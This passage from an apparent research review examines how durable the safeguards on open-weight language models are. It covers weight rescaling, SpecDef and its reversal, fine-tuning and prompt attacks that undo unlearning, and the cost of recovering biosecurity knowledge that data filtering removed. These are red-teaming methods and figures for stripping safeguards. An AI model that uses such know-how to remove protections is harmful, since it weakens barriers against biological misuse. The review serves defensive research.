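In the two-weight model, if the learning rate is 0.01 and coming within 0.001 of the target counts as recovery, a guaranteed minimum number of recovery steps can be no higher than one when it is based on a quantity that is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This holds even though recovery from (1, 1) takes far longer.

This ceiling would be harmless if every version of a model without the dangerous information were slow to recover it. Rosati and colleagues give a counterexample. The input $X$ is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$, so every output is 0 and contains no information about the correct answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$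 to 1, and every answer is then correct. A certificate that uses only the absence of information therefore can't guarantee that an attack will take more than one step, which is the minimum for any attack that hasn't already succeeded at release.

A slight variation gives the opposite result. If the output is $abX$, releasing the model at $a = 0$, $b = 1$ allows recovery in one step, but at $a = 0$, $b = 0$ the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. Both versions contain zero information about the answer, so that figure can't be used to predict which one an attacker will face.

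The one-step example is deliberately easy, because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. Rosati and colleagues also tested small language models. They used further training to remove BERT-Tiny's ability to recognize two of four news categories, and the model then took 280 steps to relearn them. Rescaling its weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged reduced this to 25 steps. They report that rescaling also changed how quickly models trained on filtered data recovered.

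The BERT comparison is a single pair of runs, and both used plain gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues' exact result for rescaling also applies only to plain gradient descent. Most people fine-tune with methods such as AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. In another of their experiments, changing one scaling factor increased the median recovery time from 1 step to about 300, but an attacker could have canceled the difference entirely by changing the learning rate. These results show that recovery time can vary a great deal while information stays the same, but not how much it would vary for an attacker who tunes every setting.

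The theorem also does not prove that removing information is useless. Rosati and colleagues say that it may well slow an attack, but that a guarantee would also have to limit how much progress the attacker can make during training. Such a guarantee is much harder to provide than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images, because an attacker who holds the weights changes the model that the developer measured. An image classifier stays the same while the attacker changes the picture, so Cohen and colleagues can measure it once.

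### Guarantees about the speed of training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had already tried to limit the attacker's progress directly, by increasing the curvature of the loss to slow training.

A loss can be shaped like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. Training steps that are too long bounce between the sides and climb out of the valley, but steps short enough for the sides make very slow progress along the floor. If the sides curve 10,000 times as sharply as the floor, and the learning rate is safely matched to the sides, halving the remaining distance along the floor takes about 6,900 steps.

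In the most favorable case they consider, with a bowl-shaped loss and the best possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps $k$ needed to get within $h$ of the lowest loss is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{h}} - 1 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ is the best point and $L$ measures the sharpest curvature. Multiplying $L$ by 100 multiplies the number of steps by about 10. But such formulas describe the hardest losses that fit the assumptions, so a particular model could be easier to train than the formula suggests.

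Their defense, SpecDef, greatly enlarges a few of the factors by which selected layers stretch their inputs, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. This is like moving the two-weight model from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) and beyond. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its biosecurity knowledge unlearned, ordinary fine-tuning took an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate, to raise the score on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60 percent. When SpecDef multiplied the chosen factors by 10,000, every fine-tuning run at all five learning rates ruined the model within about 20 steps. SpecDef changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point. Three optimizers designed to cope with curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

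The theory behind this result depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, and for the formula above it must also be bowl-shaped around the starting point.
- The training data have a limited size, and the parts of the network between the weight tables do not greatly magnify differences.
- The attacker does not train a new model from scratch or distill one, which means training a new model to copy the old one's outputs.
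- The attacker trains the model in the form in which the developer released it.

A determined attacker has no reason to respect the last of these. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure, because someone who recognizes the added layers can reverse the change. They also prove more generally that if a defense raises the largest stretching factor to $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. A factor of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size.

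They tested this on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended. To restore normal training, the attacker needed a model about four to ten times larger than the defended one, depending on the strength of the defense. Memory use rose from 1.6 gigabytes to as much as 9.3, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These requirements are modest because the model is so small. The same proportional increases would be more of an obstacle with a very large model, but not for an attacker with plenty of computing power.

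SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open models. It may still help prevent accidental damage to a safeguard, and Rosati and colleagues recommend it for cases without an adversary. Against an adversary, they think their result rules out any guarantee that depends only on slowing convergence. That conclusion covers a broad class of defenses, but it relies on their assumptions about networks and data, and it doesn't cover safeguards that work differently.

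### Budgets in place of distances

Without a meaningful distance between original and modified weights, a developer can limit a claim by the resources an attacker uses. Qi and colleagues take as their example the TL-15 rating for safes, which covers 15 minutes of attack. They argue that a developer who claims general durability must test against every way of changing weights, including pruning, which deletes some of them. A developer who claims less must say exactly which attacks the claim covers, as the TL-15 rating does.

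The RepNoise and TAR papers limited their claims in this way, but Qi and colleagues got past both defenses while staying mostly within those limits. So a carefully limited claim can be as wrong as a sweeping one, although it is easier to check.

A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful if an alarm brings someone within ten. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a delay is useful only if it costs more than the attacker is willing to pay. The attacker also sets a budget after release, when the developer's figure is already public. If a developer shows that a safeguard survives $500 of fine-tuning, an attacker can plan to spend $5,000. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to commit first, but a developer who releases weights has to commit before the attacker does.

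This is a serious objection to replacing $\varepsilon$ with a budget, but it doesn't make budgets useless, because many people who would spend $50 won't spend $50,000. Developers also should want resistance only up to a limit, since an attacker who faces a high enough cost will instead train or distill a model without the safeguard. But below that limit, Rosati and colleagues expect even a substantial training cost to deter only attackers with little skill or money, and not a state that wants to develop weapons.

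A budget also gives less protection as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove at release will cost $125 to remove six years later, even if nobody finds a better attack. A developer who wants the protection to last would have to set the budget well above what today's attackers can afford.

The unit of the budget also matters. Researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, but the number of steps an attack needs can depend on how the weights are scaled. A tester who fine-tuned the model as released would give SpecDef an excellent rating, since more steps never helped. Yet when Rosati and colleagues defended one layer of the Llama model with a multiplier of one billion, an attacker who added three layers needed only 30 steps. A rating in money or computing time that included preparing the model would have counted that attack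 properly, but only if the tester had thought to try it.

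## Experiments that attack the same models through inputs and through weights

Most researchers who test a safeguard attack it through either the prompt or the weights. A few have attacked the same models both ways, which directly tests whether the safeguards that best resist prompt attacks also best resist fine-tuning. If they do, the record for one kind of attack is informative about the other.

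### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had published, for a total of 65 models. They measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biosecurity questions, on which guessing scores 25 percent and the original model scored 70 percent.

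The researchers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks worked through the prompt, including two that used gradients and one written by hand. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its activations while it ran, one deleted 15 percent of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless encyclopedia text. Each adversarial prompt had to work for all the questions at once, so a higher score probably meant that the model had recovered knowledge, not that the prompt had forced particular answers.

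The table gives the best version from each method. Che and colleagues chose these versions with a score that rewards forgetting and penalizes the loss of general abilities. The figures are percentages of biosecurity questions answered correctly.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
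| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Prompts restored at most 14 points, while tampering restored at least 31 for every method except TAR. The TAR model was hardly usable, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama.

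Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, though that limit may not apply to every result, because their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. One attack took a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology and raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also required less computation than a gradient-based search for a prompt, taking at most a few dozen steps where the search took thousands of runs of the model.

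### Three components

To see whether the attacks had anything in common, Che and colleagues arranged their results in a grid, where $A_{ij}$ is the number of points that attack $j$ restored to model $i$. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that can reproduce most of the grid:

$$A_{ij} \approx \bar{A}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{ik}\, v_{kj} .$$

Here $\bar{A}_j$ is the average effect of attack $j$, $s_{ik}$ is model $i$'s position on scale $k$, and $v_{kj}$ is how strongly attack $j$ depends on scale $k$. Three scales accounted for 89 percent of the variation across the eleven attacks. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) took this as some evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms inside the model.

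The three-scale result is weaker evidence of a link between prompts and fine-tuning than it sounds. Two scales would account for all of the variation if the five prompt attacks always succeeded or failed together, the six tampering attacks did the same, and the two groups were unrelated. The actual results partly fit this pattern. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while the tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. The most important of the three scales seemed to separate the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology texts from the other nine.

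The tampering attacks whose gains correlated best with those of the prompt attacks disturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned on harmless text. Some of that correlation may come from how the researchers built their set of models. A version saved early in unlearning may still score 65, so no attack can restore much, while a version that has dropped to 26 can gain more than 40 points from any attack that works. Gains from unrelated attacks would therefore tend to rise together. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the versions that had unlearned well, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it. They also note that the 65 results are not independent, and decline to use them for formal significance tests.

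They repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. This time they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of their five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

### Fine-tuning as an upper bound

The relative strength of the attacks was more consistent. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Only the coauthors connected with the institute had seen this attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well as it on 60 of the 65 models, and the correlations were weaker.

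The pattern held even less well against Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning generally did not beat it on the refusal models. Whether a short fine-tuning run beats prompting therefore depends on how strong the prompts are. This result doesn't contradict the containment argument, because someone who holds the weights can use Cascade too.

Che and colleagues wanted to use the results of tampering attacks to predict how well prompt attacks would work, so that a company with a closed model could prepare for jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. Adding tampering results to their predictions for the most successful prompt attack improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. It did not improve their predictions for the average prompt attack.

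Forecasting whether safeguards on open weights will hold requires the opposite inference, from the results of prompt attacks to the results of tampering. If these models are typical, a safeguard that fails against prompts will probably fail against fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning may still break a safeguard that withstands prompts, as it did in most of the models in the table.

### Correlations and failure rates

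Even a perfect correlation is compatible with completely different failure rates. Suppose prompts restore 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points to five models, while fine-tuning restores 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35. Writing $I_i$ for the gain from prompts and $T_i$ for the gain from tampering,

$$T_i = a + b\,I_i , \qquad a = 30,\; b = 1 .$$

The correlation is exactly 1, as it would be for any $a$ and any positive $b$. But if an attack has to restore 10 points to count as a break, prompts break none of the five models and fine-tuning breaks all of them. To predict one failure rate from the other, a forecaster needs $a$ and $b$, and can learn them only from models that someone has attacked with both prompts and fine-tuning.

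The table of unlearning methods shows nearly as large a gap. By the same ten-point rule, prompts broke one of the eight models and tampering broke seven. Using the prompt failure rate to predict tampering failures would have given one instead of seven. Che and colleagues used general-purpose attacks, so prompts adapted to each defense, like those of Nasr and colleagues, might narrow the gap.

A correlation can still support a shared cause. One plausible cause is that dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, where either a clever prompt or a little training can elicit it. If so, successful jailbreaks are a reason to suspect that the knowledge is still there, and therefore that fine-tuning will recover it.

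This reasoning applies to language models. Che and colleagues tested no image classifiers, so their results help support the inference from prompt attacks to weight attacks, but not the earlier inference from altered images to prompt attacks. They also used a single base model, and other models may behave differently.

### Safeguards that resist only one kind of attack

Llama-2 is the best-known example of a model that withstood attacks through its inputs but not through its weights. According to Mazeika, Meta's Llama models were researchers' first example of language models that were robust to input attacks. But he recalls that someone removed Llama-2's safeguards by fine-tuning within a week of its release.

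Tamirisa and colleagues found a similar split when they compared TAR with two jailbreak defenses, Circuit Breakers and R2D2, which was trained against a gradient-based prompt attack. Both resisted jailbreaks before any tampering. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers and 78.3 percent against R2D2, compared with 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training. R2D2 used a different base model, but Circuit Breakers started from the same Llama model as the ordinary one, so its extra protection against prompts had at best disappeared.

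TAR had the opposite emphasis. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded prompt attacks from their threat model and left defense against them to future work. The early public TAR model had a weakness of this kind, failing on reformatted questions. The team traced this failure to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and it disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained. A developer can evidently work on resistance to fine-tuning without checking whether rewording a question defeats the safeguard.

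*HARC* (2026), which proposes a refusal defense, reports slightly better results for Circuit Breakers. In fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, HARC's own defense collapsed after about 160 harmful examples, roughly as fast as ordinary refusal training, while Circuit Breakers lasted for about 400. The paper's explanation is that Circuit Breakers changes a larger part of the model's activations, which leaves an attacker more to undo. The advantage is small, though, because at 32 examples per step, the additional 240 examples would take fewer than eight steps.

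### Training against one attack and testing with another

These comparisons don't show whether a developer could deliberately get both kinds of robustness from the same training. Latent adversarial training is a natural candidate. It disturbs a model's activations in ways meant to bring out bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. Like an input attack, these disturbances don't change the weights, but they act deeper inside the model.

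The results are mixed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an earlier finding that this training improves the tamper resistance of other safeguards. In its own tests, adding the training to Circuit Breakers made little difference overall but tended to help against some input attacks. In Che and colleagues' experiment, adding it to RMU raised the model's hazardous score after both the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack. Casper, who had worked on the technique for several years, said it helped but did not solve the problem as he had hoped it would.

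Hossain and colleagues ran tampering tests on latent adversarial training and three other defenses that work on activations. One of them, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Robustness to one input attack doesn't always carry over to another, either. In an image experiment, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) found that training against norm-bounded changes made the classifier more vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

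Training against changes to the weights may carry over better to inputs. Consider one layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, there is a change to the weights that has exactly the same effect on the output:

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+\Delta)\,x \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta = \frac{W\delta\, x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2} .$$

A layer that behaves well under every weight change up to some size will therefore also behave well under small enough changes to its input. The reverse doesn't follow, because one weight change affects the layer's response to every input, while an attacker who could change only inputs would need a separate $\delta$ for each, and such a $\delta$ may not exist. The calculation covers a single layer, and a jailbreak isn't a small change, so the result only suggests that robustness is more likely to carry over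 from weights to inputs than from inputs to weights. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) describes more general theoretical work that links training against weight changes with adversarial training on inputs.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that unlearning under small, damaging changes to the weights made models more resistant to both relearning and jailbreaks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) goes further with PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing after the resulting weight changes.

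The main tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The fine-tuning attack ran for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this attack, and the percentage that succeeded with two kinds of jailbreak against the defended model before fine-tuning.

| Training | After fine-tuning | Gradient-based jailbreak (GCG) | Jailbreak written by another model (PAIR) |
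|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0 | 53.5 | 95.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 44.0 | 85.5 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 67.5 | 100 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 15.0 | 53.5 |

PATCHER also blocked more GCG attacks than latent adversarial training, which let 47 percent through, and did about as well against PAIR. Its training included no simulated jailbreaks, so this is the clearest sign that making a model resistant to tampering can also make it resistant to adversarial prompts.

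Across the five methods, the correlation between the fine-tuning and GCG columns is about 0.87. Among the four methods other than PATCHER, it is only about 0.60. TAR and Vaccine also did worse than ordinary refusal training on all three measures, perhaps because they taught this small model to refuse less firmly, which would have weakened it against any attack. Only PATCHER's inventors have tested it so far, and its advantage depended on the attacker's data. When they fine-tuned on a different harmful data set, 71.4 percent of the same requests succeeded, against 76.1 percent for ordinary refusal training.

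## Experiments with models that were never taught the dangerous material

PATCHER and the safeguards that Che and colleagues attacked are all meant to control something the model has already learned, as were the input defenses in the older record. Data filtering leaves the model with no hidden ability to unlock, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. This is the best reason to think that the record of input defenses is a poor guide to at least some safeguards in weights.

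Tse and colleagues argue that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. EleutherAI, a research group that helped run the largest experiment of this kind, similarly says in its post on *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help someone if it knows nothing about the subject. Both are right about reactivation, but someone who holds the weights can also train the model on the missing material, so the protection depends on how much effort that takes.

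Safeguards that only suppress knowledge are much easier to undo. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports attacks on safeguards such as TAR and SEAM that involved no fine-tuning. The attacks succeeded 16 to 97 percent of the time, whereas the safeguards failed less than 10 percent of the time when not attacked. This is further evidence that the knowledge survives such safeguards.

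### A filter for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on versions filtered to remove the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover.

The filter has two stages. The first searches for technical terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the target subjects. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The second stage runs a small classifier on the remaining documents to determine which to discard. Running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

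The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the word list flags. It removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5 percent.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones repeated some text to reach that total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But none of the models was strong for its size, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer about half of the biosecurity questions.

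O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer to those questions scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

### Ten thousand steps

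The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, which took nearly 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same result less favorably, writing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover what the filter removed. By either account, filtering made the attack take longer but did not make it impossible.

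O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which should teach a model almost nothing about biological weapons. Circuit Breakers soon stopped working, because even harmless training can disturb a safeguard that suppresses knowledge the model still has. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects did not change, since the encyclopedia text couldn't supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

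To teach the model falsehoods, the researchers had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents with deliberate errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the altered text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

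### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker can also give the model the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, each paired with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they could read the passage. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the passage.

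This is a gap in the protection, but the test doesn't show how much help an attacker would get. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the passage, so a model could succeed just by reading it. They also point out that someone who can find the right document for the model could read it themselves. The model would be more dangerous if it could combine many documents, explain them to a novice and correct the novice's mistakes. These abilities depend heavily on general reasoning, which the filter is meant to preserve.

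### The same models after rescaling

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one again. They had proved that missing information can't by itself guarantee a slow attack, and they wanted to see whether this mattered for real models. Before some of the attacks, they rescaled the weights without changing any outputs. They then trained each model on multiple-choice biosecurity questions for 293 updates and repeated each run with three random seeds.

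The table shows the average percentage of correct answers after the attack. The last column gives the median number of updates before a model first answered 60 percent of the training questions correctly.

| Model | Training questions | 100 new questions | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
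| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the new questions, which are a better test of whether it had learned the subject, rescaling closed about 9 points of a 15-point gap. The remaining 6 points are six questions, and the rescaled model's results varied by about 5 points between runs, so this test is too small to show whether the filter still gave some protection.

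Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered model slower, but they report no attempt to make the unfiltered model learn faster. An attacker would use the fastest version of either model, so a fair comparison needs the fastest version of both. If rescaling also sped up the unfiltered model, much of the original gap between the two might return.

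The attack also used only about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* used hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text and more than thirty times as many updates. Rosati and colleagues drew their questions from the full set, including questions a model can answer without knowing any biology. The filtered model as released ended at 45.3 percent on the new questions, almost exactly the score for always choosing the longest answer. Some of the improvement in all four cases may therefore have come from learning patterns in the questions rather than biology.

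Even so, the rerun weakens the original result. O'Brien and colleagues measured how long the filter withstood particular attacks on weights with one scaling. An attacker can change that scaling in a single pass over some of the weights, without training or data. So 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum, and nobody has yet shown how far a well-chosen rescaling would reduce it in the original attack. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

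### Other filtered models

Results vary widely in experiments with other models and subjects, partly because the experiments measure recovery in different ways. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion weights, this slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. The slowdown was greater in larger models.

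That figure describes how little medicine a model learns from training data without it. An attacker who fine-tunes on medical text supplies what was missing, and the model can catch up much faster. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text filtered models with up to about 1 billion weights needed before they could predict new medical text as well as unfiltered models. At the largest size, a model whose training data had whole documents removed needed only 100,000 tokens, and one whose training data had individual tokens removed needed 230,000.

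These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. At that experiment's batch size, 100,000 tokens would take about three steps. But a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, which probably takes much more training. The apparent strength of a filter therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

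Glarou and Jaggi also tried combining withholding with suppression. Their method, DETER, filters out medical documents and then uses some of them as negative examples during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. In simplified form,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_F),$$

where $D_F$ is the subset of the removed documents that serves as negative examples, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, while this step adds it.

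The attack on the largest DETER model took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as an attack on a model protected by filtering alone. For the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, it took only three times as many. Applying suppression to a filtered model after training raised the number of tokens needed by less than half at every size. This suggests that suppression works better while the model is still learning related subjects. DETER reduced general ability only slightly, but it made the models worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

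The growth with size is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 64 steps at the batch size used in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate and schedule for the attacker, which makes their comparison fairer than many earlier ones. But only the method's inventors have reported results, and rescaling the weights might reduce the advantage.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can help design new proteins, and developers have left viral sequences out of the training data for some of them to make misuse harder. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was larger in bigger models.

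Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, a common AI processor. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79. The attack slightly reduced performance on nonviral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

Recovery took more compute in larger models, but this may not mean that very large models would be strongly protected, because each training step also takes more compute in a larger model. Training is usually estimated to take six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. By that estimate, recovery took 4,000 to 4,500 steps in the model with 650 million weights and 3,000 to 5,000 steps in the model with 3 billion. The increase in compute between those two sizes may therefore come only from the extra compute per step.

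### What a filter can withhold

Filtering seems to work for facts that appear in a small, recognizable part of the training data, but less well for general tendencies such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs little specific knowledge to be rude or compliant, so it can pick up these tendencies from almost any text.

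Casper and colleagues also report that, in the studies they reviewed, filtering out an entire scientific field gave more durable protection than filtering out a narrow topic. One likely reason is that a model can work out much of a narrow topic from what it knows about the rest of the field. They add that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that the details of how a developer filters may matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish those details.

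Filtering is harder in computer security, because finding a software flaw to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge. They also ask whether capable models could infer dangerous facts from harmless documents that passed the filter. If so, developers may have to remove more and more material as models improve.

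Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes research on whether filtering or later training can reduce capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge. The company calls this an "active research question rather than an established solution."

Thinking Machines relied on other evidence when it decided to release the Inkling models. It tested them for dangerous abilities, had four outside organizations examine Inkling, and fine-tuned the models to find out how much harm an attacker could do with them. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add much to the risk from existing open models. As with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, this reasoning works only for models that are not very dangerous without their safeguards.

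### The price of teaching

An attacker who wants to undo a filter has to pay for computing and also obtain the missing material. The computing is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 10 hours on a single H200, a processor similar to the H100, and cost about $50. One analyst's rough estimate is about $200. The original report of 17 hours on two H200s could describe one attack or all four, which may explain the gap. The rule of six operations per weight per token supports the lower figure.

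O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing required is unlikely to stop anyone. They think getting the material could be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That sum overstates the attacker's costs because it includes the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. For proteins, the missing sequences are already in a public database. An attacker who needed unpublished laboratory knowledge would face a much larger obstacle, but nobody has measured how much such material would improve the results of fine-tuning.

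This makes filtering different from the failed image defenses in a way that a count of broken defenses would not show. Even if someone eventually restores the missing ability in every filtered model, the filter may have forced them to find material and expertise they would not otherwise have needed. If the material can be downloaded for free, the filter adds little more than the cost of computing.

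As with other safeguards, the cost of training a comparable model from scratch limits how much protection a filter can add. Training a model in *Deep Ignorance* took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. If the attack costs $50, training from scratch at the same price per token would cost about $90,000. The practical limit is probably lower, because most of those tokens taught the model things unrelated to biological weapons, which the attacker gets from the released weights.

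The ceiling also falls over time. If $C_0$ is the cost of training a model today and training becomes $g$ times cheaper each year, the cost after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

The same analyst assumes that better hardware makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Better training methods might raise the total improvement to 4.2 times a year, although their progress is irregular and hard to predict. The table applies these rough rates to the *Deep Ignorance* models and to a model that costs $10 million to train.

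| Training cost today | After three years, hardware only | After three years, hardware and methods |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $33,000 | $1,200 |
| $10 million | $3.6 million | $135,000 |

At the faster rate, even a perfect filter on the smaller model would offer little protection against a determined attacker after three years. A perfect filter could protect the larger model much more, but existing filters provide very little of that protection. If undoing a filter took the same number of tokens in a model 100 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would cost about $5,000 today.

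These ceilings also hold only if the attacker has no easier way to get the same ability. If another developer releases an equally capable model without the filter, the attacker can download that one instead of training anything.

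## Records from other fields where the attacker holds the protected object

Engineers in other fields have long tried to protect something inside an object that they hand to a possible attacker. Their results are rival reference classes for tamper-resistant weights. In these fields, unlike in defenses against altered images, the attacker owns the protected object and gains by changing it or taking it apart.

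### Keys hidden in software

An app that plays paid films needs a secret key to decrypt them, which the phone's owner may want to extract. White-box cryptography tries to prevent this by building the key into the program so thoroughly that nobody can find it. In *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker who can read and change the program, search all the memory it uses and switch off any source of randomness. This attacker is much like someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Ordinary cryptography assumes an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs, much like a customer of a closed model.

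The earliest designs, from the early 2000s, split the cipher into small operations and replace each one with a scrambled lookup table. For an operation $\text{op}$, the program stores only

$$T = g \circ \text{op} \circ f^{-1},$$

where $f^{-1}$ removes the scrambling that the previous table added and $g$ adds a new one for the next table to remove. The scramblings cancel over the whole program, so it gives correct results, but no single table shows the key. SpecDef, the defense that distorts some of a model's layers and adds others to cancel the distortion, relies on a similar trick.

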